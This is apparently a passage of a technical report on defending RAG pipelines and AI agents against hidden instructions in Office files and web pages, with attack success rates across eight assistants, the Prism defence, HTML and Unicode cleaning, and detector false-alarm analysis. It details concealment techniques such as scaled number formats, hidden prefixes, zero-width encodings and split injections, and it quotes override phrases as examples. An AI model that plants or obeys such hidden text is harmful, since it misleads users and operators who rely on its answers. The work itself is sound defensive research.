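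The extracted text also depends on the extractor's settings and version. Liu and colleagues found that version 3.8.3 of pandoc, a document converter, missed text boxes placed off the page in Word, but version 3.10 returned them. Pandoc also dropped the targets of hyperlinks when it wrote plain text but kept them when it wrote Markdown. Apache Tika's *Class OfficeParserConfig* lists separate switches for speaker notes, headers and footers, text in drawings, and slide masters, and the speaker-notes switch is on by default. Version 4 of Tika also changed which branch it reads when a Word file contains two versions of the same content, so an upgrade can change the extracted text even if the operator's settings stay the same.

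The canary audit for PDFs works for Office files with a different set of tests. These probes cover the main divergences from both studies:

| Probe | Correct output | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Cell with a scaling number format | The displayed value | The stored value |
| Formula with an outdated saved result | The recalculated value | The saved result |
| Hidden row, column and sheet | No canary | A canary among the visible data |
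| Word header, footer, footnote and text box | All four canaries | One or more missing |
| Hidden prefix before a visible word | The visible word | The two joined together |
| Slide with two slightly uneven rows of boxes | Row by row, left to right | File order, or order by exact height |

Li ran a similar test with boxes A and B above C and D. Python-pptx and Tika returned C, A, D, B. Markitdown and Unstructured, another general-purpose extractor, returned B, A, D, C. Only Docling returned the boxes in the order a person would read them.

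Operators need to decide whether to keep speaker notes and image descriptions before testing how the extractor handles them. Li counts both as invisible because the default view leaves them out, but Liu and colleagues leave speaker notes out of their catalogue because PowerPoint displays them in a dedicated area. Notes may contain most of a presentation's explanation, and image descriptions help blind readers, so an operator may want to keep them. If so, the pipeline should label each chunk with the place its text came from, so that a hidden claim in a speaker note is not mistaken for slide text.

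### Results on eight assistants and agents

Li turned these divergences into five attacks and tried them in October 2026 on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are programs that can run commands and inspect files themselves. The chat assistants received the request "Summarize this file". The agents received a task suited to each document, such as finding the amount due on an invoice. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the attacker's version without pointing out a discrepancy. Each system had ten trials per attack:

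| System | Number format | Hidden claim | Hidden prefix | Missing footer | Slide order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (chat) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 86% |
| Codex (agent) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 82% |
| Claude (chat) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (chat) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT (chat) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
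| Claude Code (agent) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Antigravity (agent) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and in 75% of those on chat assistants. The number format attack was the most effective, misleading seven of the eight systems in at least nine of ten trials. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the 64% is a result for these files, not an estimate for Office attacks in general. Repeating a trial on the same file mostly shows whether a system is consistent. Most of the chat assistants were consistent, with each attack succeeding in either all ten trials or none.

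Products from the same company gave very different results. The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%, Gemini in 100% and Google's Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity, the two agents that did best, unpacked the files and inspected the parts. In one case Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on standard extraction. A RAG pipeline is more like these two, because it extracts the text once and the model that later answers questions can't inspect the file.

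Li then ran a controlled test of whether extraction caused the wrong answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received only extracted text and a neutral question, such as the total due on an invoice. In one condition, the text was markitdown's output from the attack file. In the other, it came from a clean file with the same visible content, stored in a form that markitdown reads correctly. Li left out the slide attack because its result depends on the extractor's ordering rule.

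For all four remaining attacks, every model gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials with the first text and the correct answer in all ten with the second. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had left those unscaled too, so the sum matched and the model accepted it. Asking a stronger model to check its figures would not help here, because every figure it receives is wrong in the same way.

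Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of 210 documents based on real financial reports. Across four services that accept Office files through an API, the planted content appeared as fact in 48% to 76% of trials, but in none of the 840 trials on matching clean files. Exactly the same 16 of the 21 attacks worked on three Claude models of different sizes, all of which received text through the same document software. As with the PDFs that Liu and Ming tested, the path from file to model mattered more than the choice of model.

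In Notion, a workspace application that lets users choose among models, all five attacks misled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every trial, but none misled Grok-4.6. All the models started from extracted text, but Grok also had a vision model look at the rendered document, which is one way to avoid the problem.

### Why unusual structure is a weak warning sign

A simple detector might flag any file with hidden text, speaker notes or odd number formats. Li counted how often ordinary files contain such things, using 2,229 documents from a collection of US government files and from national open-data sites:

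| Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Speaker notes | 71% of presentations |
| Footer | 56% of Word documents |
| Header | 24% of Word documents |
| Hidden text | 7% of Word documents |
| Number format that materially changes a value | 7% of spreadsheets |
| Hidden sheet | 6% of spreadsheets |
| Text placed off the slide | 5% of presentations |

A detector that flagged speaker notes would stop about 71% of ordinary presentations. Flagging footers would be just as impractical. The missing-footer attack uses a normal footer, and the file becomes misleading only when an extractor fails to read that footer.

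Some features used in attacks, however, are rare enough to be useful for detection. Liu and colleagues wrote a detection rule for each of their 21 attacks and ran the rules on 4,263 public files. Sixteen of the features used in the attacks each appeared in fewer than 2% of files of the relevant type, and six of those did not appear at all. These sixteen include outdated formula results and number formats that replace a value with fixed text. The other five, such as image descriptions and hidden columns, each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of files.

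The two studies differ most clearly on hidden sheets, which Li found in 6% of spreadsheets and Liu and colleagues in under 2%. The files came from different collections, and a finance department's spreadsheets may differ from both. An operator can count these features in documents already in the store before deciding which features justify a manual check. Even a rare feature shows only that the extracted text may differ from what a person would see, so the pipeline has to compare the two to find out whether it does.

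### How Prism rebuilds the human view

Prism, Li's defence, works out what a person would see and gives the model that text. The specification settles most of this, so Prism can usually calculate it without drawing the page. For a file *f*, Li writes the reconstructed text as:

C(*f*) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*)))))

The steps run from the innermost function outwards:

1. **Collect the content.** Prism gathers the pieces of text, cells and positioned objects from the relevant parts of the file.
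2. **Check visibility.** It removes what the default view hides, such as hidden rows and hidden text. It removes white letters only when the page is also white. It keeps a footer if the document refers to it and drops a footer that the document never uses.
3. **Apply display rules.** It calculates how each value should look under its number format, which turns the stored 1,000,000 back into the displayed $1,000.
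4. **Put the content in order.** It follows the file's order where the specification defines one. For floating text boxes in Word, it treats boxes within about six points of each other vertically as one line and reads them from left to right. This is a rule of thumb, and an attacker can use a slightly larger gap that a person would still read as one line.
5. **Write out the text.** The visible pieces are joined in that order, so the hidden "un" never reaches "authorized".

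The specification does not fully determine where text appears on the page. Suppose a Word paragraph contains "the contract is valid" and a floating box contains the word "not". Whether a person reads "the contract is not valid" depends on where the program draws the box. Prism sends such cases to a slower fallback, which renders the file in both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look and has a vision model read each rendering. If the two readings agree, Prism uses the text in that order; otherwise it flags the passage as ambiguous.

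Rendering every file would be slower and could introduce new mistakes. For example, one of these two programs misread the number format in Li's budget. Prism therefore gets values and visibility from the calculated steps and uses the rendered images only for layout.

The calculated steps take about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. The fallback takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and almost all presentations need it. At those rates, one machine would take about seven hours to process 10,000 Word documents and about 33 hours for 10,000 presentations. That is manageable for a store that processes each file once, but 12 seconds per file is slow for an assistant whose user is waiting.

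Prism restored the human view for all five attacks. Li then made 28 more test files, seven each for hidden claims, missing text, number formats and hidden prefixes, with new wording, values and locations. Ordinary extraction gave the wrong text for all 28, and Prism gave the right text for all 28. With ordinary extraction, all 84 answers from the three models in the controlled test were wrong; with Prism, none were. This is good evidence that Prism applies general rules and does not just recognise the original files. It is weaker evidence of how Prism would handle new kinds of attack, because Li had designed it to handle the mechanisms used in all 28 files.

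Li tested the fallback separately on 26 slide layouts. The fallback found the right reading order in all 14 layouts that had only one sensible order, including eight attacks, and flagged one layout where the two programs disagreed.

Several gaps remain:

- The calculated steps do not yet read chart text or print headers in Excel, or the content of PowerPoint files, which depends on the fallback.
- Text half a point high got past the calculated steps, and Li has not tested whether the image-based fallback stops it. Text coloured to match a background picture is a similar risk.
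- Visible text on the page might influence the vision model that reads it.
- None of the 28 test files contained an outdated formula result, so an operator should test that case before relying on Prism for spreadsheets.
- Older .doc, .xls and .ppt files and encrypted files are outside its scope.

### Replacing the extractor or checking it

Prism can replace an operator's extractor or run beside it and report differences. Li recommends replacement where the operator controls how documents enter the system, as RAG operators normally do. The model then receives only the reconstructed text, and nobody has to review an alert for each hidden row. But the operator has to accept Prism's gaps, so a company with important figures in Excel charts would lose them by switching.

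In checking mode, the operator keeps the existing extractor, and Prism compares the extractor's output with the reconstruction. It reports added hidden text, missing visible text, changed values and changes in order. It flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%), three presentations and two Word documents. Several of these had real differences, such as text outside the visible slide, but no attacker had put them there. The files came from a collection for testing Apache POI, so the rate on a company's own documents could be quite different. At 2.6%, a pipeline processing 10,000 documents a month would produce about 260 false alarms.

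Checking also misses some attacks that replacement can stop. To avoid flagging ordinary slides, the checker ignores changes in line order if the words are the same, so it can pass a reordering that reverses the meaning when each box on a slide forms its own line. For presentations with contract terms or comparisons, the operator needs the text from the rendered slide.

An extractor can also read the file through the Office program itself. *EditPPT* (2026), a system for editing slides, connects to PowerPoint and reads text and formatting as PowerPoint resolves them for display. This avoids reproducing PowerPoint's rules, but the operator has to run PowerPoint and open untrusted files in it. The pipeline would still need its own rules for the order of text boxes and for speaker notes.

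An operator unsure which approach to take can start by running the checker on a few hundred documents already in the store. If most of the differences are missing footers or unscaled numbers, replacing the extractor will improve ordinary answers as well as security. If differences are rare, the operator can keep the extractor and hold back only the files the checker flags.

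## Cleaning web pages and Unicode text before indexing

A web page arrives as HTML, which is text marked up with tags, and a browser displays it according to style rules written in a language called CSS. Many extractors keep only the text between the tags and ignore the styles, so their output includes text that the browser would have hidden.

Some public web pages already contain hidden instructions to AI. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web crawl, plus two smaller sources, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors. Just over half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends alongside the page. Ordinary text extraction leaves these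 headers out, so the 4,608 instructions in HTML elements matter more to a document store.

Site owners had placed most of these instructions, often to disrupt AI crawlers or forbid reuse of their content. *Confundo* describes a similar tactic in which an owner hides false statements in a page so that any RAG system that scrapes it gives wrong answers about the site. An operator can therefore take in poisoned text from a site whose owner has never heard of the operator.

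### Why the text survives extraction

Hidden spans and off-screen text are ordinary text with a style rule that stops the browser from drawing it or places it far outside the window, but the words stay in the HTML. Tiny letters and white letters on a white background work the same way.

Image descriptions (alt text) are stored in an attribute of the image tag. Converters that turn HTML into Markdown normally keep them because Markdown's image syntax includes a description. Accessibility labels (ARIA labels) tell screen readers what a button or menu does. Plain tag-stripping removes these labels, but they are kept by tools that read the page the way a screen reader does.

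Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, but they are part of the text itself, so stripping tags does not remove them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test in which invisible characters in online posts could be fully recovered, either by copying the text or from the page source. In a PDF, only 20 of 130 such characters survived with one font and two with another.

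An attacker can hide a word from a filter by putting a zero-width character inside it, or encode a whole message in invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested encoded messages on five models. Without tools or hints about the encoding, the models followed the hidden message at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code, the rate was between 0% and 11%. When the models also had decoding instructions, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. An attacker who controls only a file can't add those instructions to the system prompt, so encoded messages are mainly a risk for agents that can run code.

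Look-alike characters are visible but misleading. The Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a, so a filter searching for a word spelled in Latin letters will miss a version with one Cyrillic letter, while a person reads it normally.

Extraction can also make models more likely to follow a hidden instruction. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 pages to summarise in four forms. The models followed the embedded instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML. In plain text, nothing distinguishes a formerly hidden sentence from the rest of the page. The HTML figure is partly misleading because a fifth of those runs failed, mostly when the page was too long for the model. A structured snapshot of the rendered page is a better comparison because only 3.5% of those runs had errors. The rate for snapshots was also 1.1%, although a snapshot may omit some hidden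 text.

### A cleaning procedure

Sanitisation removes unwanted parts of the HTML. Unicode normalisation converts different ways of encoding the same or a similar character into one standard form. An operator can combine them as follows:

1. Load the page in an automated browser so that it applies all the styles. The rule that hides a sentence may be in a separate file, where a scan of the HTML would not find it.
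2. Delete the elements that the browser does not display, together with their text.
3. Delete comments, metadata and attributes that the store does not need. Put any image descriptions worth keeping in a separate, labelled field.
4. Extract the text. This also turns HTML character codes into actual characters, which the next step needs.
5. Delete invisible characters, except where a language or an emoji requires them.
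6. Convert the text to NFC, a form of normalisation that changes how characters are encoded but not what they mean. This is the copy to store.
7. Make a second copy for screening only. Apply stronger normalisation, replace look-alike characters, and run the detectors on the result.

The order of these steps matters because a sanitiser that removes style attributes before step 2 leaves the hidden text in place but deletes the evidence that it was hidden. Character cleaning has to come before any search for suspicious phrases, because one invisible character can prevent a match. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses much the same order for résumés. It keeps the displayed text, deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike characters, and then searches for instructions.

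Standard HTML sanitisers need extra rules to remove hidden text. Cure53's *DOMPurify*, a popular open-source sanitiser, is designed to stop malicious scripts. By default it keeps CSS, ARIA labels and custom data attributes, so hidden text can pass through it. Changing the HTML after sanitising can also undo the protection, according to its documentation. Browsers now have a built-in sanitiser, which removes comments and custom data attributes by default, according to MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration*.

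### What cleaning can damage

**Accessibility text and collapsed sections.** Many sites position text off-screen or clip it so that only screen readers announce it, and attackers hide text the same way. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a survey of millions of sites, found ARIA labels on 70% of desktop pages. About 40% had markup for sections that open and close, such as a list of questions whose answers appear on a click. Step 2 would delete text in closed sections, so the operator may need to open them first.

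A filter that removes text for low contrast with its background is safer with a threshold well below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility minimum for normal text. Khodayari and colleagues treated text below 4.5 to 1 as hidden. HTTP Archive found that only 31% of mobile sites meet the minimum contrast requirements, so a filter with that threshold would delete readable text from many ordinary sites.

Image descriptions are easier to check because they are usually short. Only about 1% of images have a description of 100 characters or more, so length is a simple way to pick out descriptions for closer inspection, although a short instruction would still pass.

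**Non-Latin scripts.** Some languages need zero-width characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. Removing the zero-width joiner from the Sinhala spelling of Sri Lanka also makes it incorrect. The standard lists the letter combinations in which these characters are legitimate. The rules are meant for identifiers such as usernames, so a document pipeline also needs an exception for emoji, many of which use joiners.

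Graves recommends removing the patterns that attackers use rather than every zero-width character. These patterns include characters from the Tags block, a range of invisible characters with few legitimate uses, and long runs of zero-width characters. In one encoding Graves tested, a two-word instruction takes 96 zero-width characters in a row, far more than any normal word needs.

NFKC, the stronger Unicode normalisation often used in security filters, replaces characters with simpler equivalents. This helps a filter by turning full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it can also change the meaning of superscripts and fractions. "10⁹" becomes "109", and "1¼" becomes "11⁄4", which reads as eleven quarters. Cleaning can therefore make the indexed text differ from the source even without an attacker. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns that NFKC "must not be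 blindly applied to arbitrary text".

NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, and it leaves zero-width spaces in place, so a filter needs separate rules for both. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table that maps look-alike characters to a common form. A program can convert two strings with the table and compare the results, which the standard calls skeletons. paultendo writes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the table has about 6,565 characters and is meant for detection. Skeletons are unsuitable for storage because the table turns the digit 1 into a lower-case L, which would ruin many prices in a supplier's list, and would turn many letters in a genuine Russian document into Latin ones.

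A narrower test flags words that mix alphabets, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic а. It misses words written entirely in Cyrillic letters that look Latin, such as "ѕсоре". Searching for those too would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words.

Operators often exempt code samples from normalisation because changing a character can break a program. However, most code uses only ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols, which Unicode normalisation never alters. The exemption therefore protects little code, and it gives attackers a place to put look-alike characters.

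### Results from OpenRAG-Soc

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measures how much cleaning helps. Its benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts: 1,330 with hidden spans, 1,280 with off-screen text, 1,280 with image descriptions, 980 with ARIA labels and 1,330 with zero-width characters. The pages go through a full RAG pipeline, which normally gives the model the five best-matching chunks. The paper describes a single prompt for all settings, which tells the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

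An attack counted as successful if the model followed an embedded instruction anyway, and an automatic detector checked the answers for this. On 1,200 answers that people also labelled, the detector found 89% of the successful attacks, and 92% of the answers it flagged were successful attacks.

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitising only | Normalising only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
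| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitising roughly halves the average, with large reductions for hidden spans, off-screen text and image descriptions. Normalising (NFKC plus removing control characters) mainly helps with zero-width text. Neither does much about ARIA labels, perhaps because DOMPurify, which Guo and Wei cite as their sanitiser, keeps them by default.

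The 4.7% reflects both filtering and a rule that "All defences" adds for answering. Under this rule, the model may use only the retrieved passages, and every sentence must contain a citation. The system regenerates any sentence without one. The ARIA results show how much the rule contributes, because neither filter moved the rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, but the rate fell from 9.6% to 5.1% with all defences on.

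Averaging the better filter's result for each carrier gives about 10%, a rough estimate of what the two filters would achieve together. An operator who cleans the documents but doesn't control how the assistant answers should expect a result closer to 10% than to 4.7% on this benchmark. The citation rule is also less useful against a poisoned passage, because the model can cite the false statement as its source.

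The models were Llama 3 (in two sizes), Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, all open models from 2024 or earlier. Current models may follow fewer of these instructions, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the absolute rates. The defences ranked in the same order across the models, the search methods and three chunk sizes.

### What the filters cost

Without defences, a typical question took 1,005 milliseconds from start to finish. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds and normalising added 5. In a document store, cleaning runs when a page arrives, so users would not wait for it. Rendering each page in a browser, as the procedure above requires, takes longer than this kind of sanitising.

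Retrieval became slightly worse with both filters on. Guo and Wei measured it with mean reciprocal rank, which scores a question 1 if the first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The average over the top ten results fell from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Both drops are small, but they are averages, and a company whose documents depend on collapsed sections or non-Latin scripts could see larger ones.

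### What still gets through

Guo and Wei found that nearly half (49%) of the attacks that succeeded despite the defences were visible instructions in the body of the page. Neither filter can remove these, because they are part of what a human reader sees. The citation rule helped most against them, cutting their success by 78%. Classifiers that look for instructions can also catch some of them before indexing.

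Another 31% used zero-width or look-alike characters that the pipeline had preserved in code. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the attacker's instruction, so following the instruction looked like answering the question. Howard's hidden algebra problem succeeded in much the same way.

Barach's results also suggest that visible text is the main gap. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, 16.7% of attacks still worked against the filters alone, and every undetected instruction was visible. Marking the résumé as untrusted data in the prompt reduced the success rate to zero, but this is weak evidence because Barach used a simulated screening model that follows only instructions outside the marked section. A real model may also follow instructions inside it.

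Guo and Wei also tested the defences on 2,350 real pages from blogs, documentation sites and forums. They used the original instructions first, and then adaptive ones from a team trying to make the attack work:

| Defence | Original instructions | Adaptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalising only | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitising only | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

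The adaptive instructions raised success by about a quarter, both with no defences and with all defences on. This suggests the new wording made the model more likely to follow the instructions, rather than helping them get past the filters. An attack designed around the filters would probably raise success against the defences by more. Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the full prompt to future work. An attacker who knows the cleaning rules can write the instruction in visible text.

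## Screening for embedded instructions

Cleaning doesn't remove an instruction in an ordinary visible paragraph, so the operator also needs a detector that examines the meaning of the text. The main difficulty is avoiding false alarms, because harmless documents contain many instructions too, and attacks are rare in most collections.

### What each kind of detector reads

Pattern rules search for listed phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They are fast enough for very large collections, so Khodayari and colleagues used them to search the web. But only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in their main web crawl were real embedded instructions. The rest came from pages such as tutorials, documentation, source code and news stories about prompt injection. Rules also miss attacks that use other words. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026)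 tested a set of rules that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test and flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts about security and AI.

A small text classifier is a language model, usually with under a billion parameters, trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage and flags any that score above a threshold. It detects more wordings than a list of phrases, but it depends heavily on its training examples and processes only the text. Two common ones are Meta's Prompt Guard and a classifier from the security company ProtectAI.

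An operator can also have a general-purpose language model judge whether a passage contains instructions aimed at an AI. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), such a judge was better at ranking attacks above harmless text than any classifier tested. The judge costs more to run, and the attacker's text may influence it too. AWS's undated guide *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* warns that general-purpose models give attackers more to exploit because they aren't tuned for this task.

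A hybrid detector combines the text with features of the file, such as the text's position on the page, its colour and size, and whether it is rendered. Murray points out that a detector without this information cannot distinguish a visible instruction from a hidden one. The extracted text can be the same whether a paper prints an attack as an example or contains a hidden one.

### Where to run the detector

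| Place | Available to the detector | Missing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | All the text, plus layout, colours and fonts | The user's question | Once per file |
| Extracted text | The whole document | Whether a person could see the text | Once per file |
| Chunk | One passage | The rest of the document, and whether the text was visible | Once per chunk |
| Retrieved passage | The question and all the passages retrieved for it | The original file | At every question |

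Detectors designed for short prompts may work poorly when they screen a whole document at once. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long inputs for four tasks: reviewing papers, screening résumés, summarising emails and reviewing code. Two flagged every item, malicious or not, and two flagged nothing. Another, PIShield, raised no false alarms but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks, depending on the task. The benchmark used synthetic data and one style of attack, and the results don't prove that length caused the errors, but they are a good reason to test a detector on text as long as it will receive in use.

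Chunks are short enough for most classifiers, but each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless report of 50 chunks has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. An operator who quarantines a whole file whenever one of its chunks is flagged will therefore get far more false alarms than the per-chunk rate suggests.

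Splitting can also divide an instruction so that neither half looks suspicious. The model may still combine the halves if the system retrieves both. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks on AI agents succeeded in 41% to 48% of trials on average when the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs, although the set-up also gave the models other help in combining them. In a RAG system, the attacker can't be sure that the system will retrieve both chunks for the same question. The operator can reduce the risk by screening the text in overlapping windows longer than a chunk before splitting it.

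Extraction removes the evidence that text was hidden, so the pipeline has to check visibility in the original file and attach the result to every chunk as metadata. A later detector can then treat "ignore the previous steps" in a hidden span differently from the same words in a printed manual.

Checking passages after retrieval has the advantage that the user's question is available. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read the question and the passage together. One test used 120 pairs of passages, and the two passages in each pair contained the same sentence, once as legitimate documentation and once as an attack. For example, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk-utility manual but suspicious in a news story. The model classified both passages correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with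 17.5% for a keyword filter and 54% for ProtectAI's classifier, which read only the passage. The classifier's result shows that many cases can be decided from the surrounding text without the question.

Rai also found that recall fell to zero when the model couldn't read the passage, while including the user's question mainly reduced false alarms. This suggests that screening on arrival, before anyone has asked a question, loses little recall. The late check took 293 to 404 milliseconds per request, and the user has to wait for it. All of these results come from synthetic data made by the same process as the training data.

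### What file structure adds in CrackedPDFs

*CrackedPDFs* tests whether information about the file improves detection. The benchmark has 29,322 one-page PDFs based on 4,983 generated documents, including memos, invoices, worksheets and policy notices. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction, for example one placed off the page or written in tiny or white letters. The other 19,548 are harmless. They include matched controls, which are based on the same documents as the injected files and make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising traces of the software that made the files.

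The researchers kept all versions of a base document together when they divided the files into training and test sets. The test set had 2,919 files: 973 with a hidden instruction and 1,946 harmless ones, half of them matched controls. They reported the results mainly as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

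| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the extracted text | 1.000 |
| Hybrid of text and file structure | 0.960 |
| File structure only, XGBoost | 0.651 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.623 |
| File structure only, logistic regression | 0.502 |
| Extracted text only, Prompt Guard | 0.390 |

Prompt Guard caught about 245 of the 973 attacks, a recall of 0.252. Its precision, inferred from its F1, was about 86%, so most of what it flagged was malicious. The models that used only file structure were also weak, because structure doesn't show whether the text is an instruction.

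The gap between the hybrid and Prompt Guard probably overstates the value of file structure, because the researchers trained the hybrid on files from the same generator as the test set but used Prompt Guard as is. A text classifier trained on the same files would be a fairer comparison.

The perfect score of the word-frequency model at the top of the benchmark table is misleading. The researchers had put a fixed marker and an identifying code around each hidden instruction to check that the injection had worked. They found these markers and other synthetic phrases among the words the model weighted most heavily. The model had learned a shortcut that would be useless against a real attacker, whose files would have no such markers. The researchers removed the markers from the hybrid's input, and an audit found none left. Anyone who trains a detector on generated attacks can check for similar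 shortcuts by listing the words or features that contribute most to its decisions.

The hybrid also failed on some kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of its training data. One was the acrostic, which spells out a message with letters from visible text. The hybrid gave the injected file a higher score than its matched control in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. On another attack, which uses tiny glyphs, it ranked every pair correctly, but its F1 against all the harmless test files was low. Ranking pairs correctly is little use to an operator, who won't have a matched harmless version of each real file.

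### From 78 false alarms to 4,000

On the main test, the hybrid caught 971 of the 973 malicious files and flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.0%. A third of the test files were malicious, so 93% of the flagged files were real attacks. Most document stores would have a far lower proportion of malicious files, so a smaller share of the flagged files would be real attacks.

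Suppose a company takes in 100,000 PDFs, 10 of them malicious, and the detector performs as it did in the test:

- Malicious files flagged: 10 × 971/973 ≈ 10
- Harmless files flagged: 99,990 × 78/1,946 ≈ 4,000
- Share of flagged files that are malicious: 10/4,010 ≈ 0.25%

At two minutes per file, a reviewer would spend more than 130 hours finding ten attacks. Reducing the false alarms to ten as well would require a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is 400 times lower. PhantomLint, which compares suspicious passages with the rendered page, would raise about 92 false alarms at the 0.092% rate that Murray measured.

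A rate of ten in 100,000 may be too high for an ordinary web crawl. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed embedded instructions on 9,676 pages in their main crawl, or fewer than one in 100,000 addresses. Their search would have missed unfamiliar wordings, so the real number is higher. The pages were concentrated on 285 hosts, so a company that crawls one of those hosts could take in hundreds at once. The rate is probably also higher in collections such as résumés, whose writers could gain from influencing an AI.

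The 4.0% is also an average of two very different rates. *CrackedPDFs* reports 95.9% accuracy on a set of 1,946 files containing only the 973 injected files and their 973 matched controls, which means 79 or 80 errors. Assuming the same threshold, two of these are the missed attacks and the other 77 or 78 are false alarms on the controls. The whole test set had only 78 false alarms, so at most one was on the other 973 harmless files. The hybrid therefore flagged about 8% of the matched controls and almost none of the other harmless files.

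The estimate of 4,000 false alarms is right only if half of the company's harmless files resemble the controls. If 5% do, the number is closer to 400. If none do, it could be near zero, although 973 files are too few to rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would still produce 300 false alarms. It is also unclear which real documents would resemble the controls. Scans with an OCR layer and files from unusual software might, but the benchmark's harmless files are all synthetic single pages. The company would have to run the detector on a sample of its own documents to find out.

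### Over-defence

Detectors sometimes flag harmless text because it shares vocabulary or phrasing with attacks. A detector that does this is called over-defensive.

The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. They then tried it on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they mentioned subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts, and it flagged 31% of them. It had the highest error rate, 59%, on prompts phrased as instructions, such as requests for the model to play a role.

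Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three kinds of model and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of these harmless prompts. This is because the false alarms scored as high as real attacks. In one run on a larger set of harmless prompts, 63% scored below 0.1 and 32% scored above 0.9.

Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security vocabulary to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar examples that they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. An operator who writes a few dozen harmless test sentences, trains on them and sees the false alarms disappear could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector will also raise few false alarms on other text.

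These were mostly prompts, not documents, and the researchers chose them to be difficult. But in the same study, a simple word-frequency model flagged 25% of real legal text from the European Court of Human Rights, compared with about 1% or less of medical, financial and programming text. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found a false positive rate of 5.7% on harmless retrieved passages. Most of the errors involved text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation, which a company assistant for IT staff would depend on.

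Over-defence varies considerably between models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attacks. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts.

### One classifier, two Swedish agencies

Källman and Sjödahl (2026), in *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, show how much results can vary within a single system. Their master's thesis tests a validation layer for SVEA, an assistant for the Swedish public sector. The layer screens chunks in the database before users can retrieve them. They added known injection prompts to documents from two public bodies and screened everything with ProtectAI's classifier:

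| | Swedish government | Media authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 16,828 | 5,537 |
| Source documents | 86 | 692 |
| Injected prompts | 300 | 92 |
| Recall | 64.0% | 79.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 10.1% |
| Precision | 55.0% | 11.7% |
| F1 | 0.592 | 0.204 |
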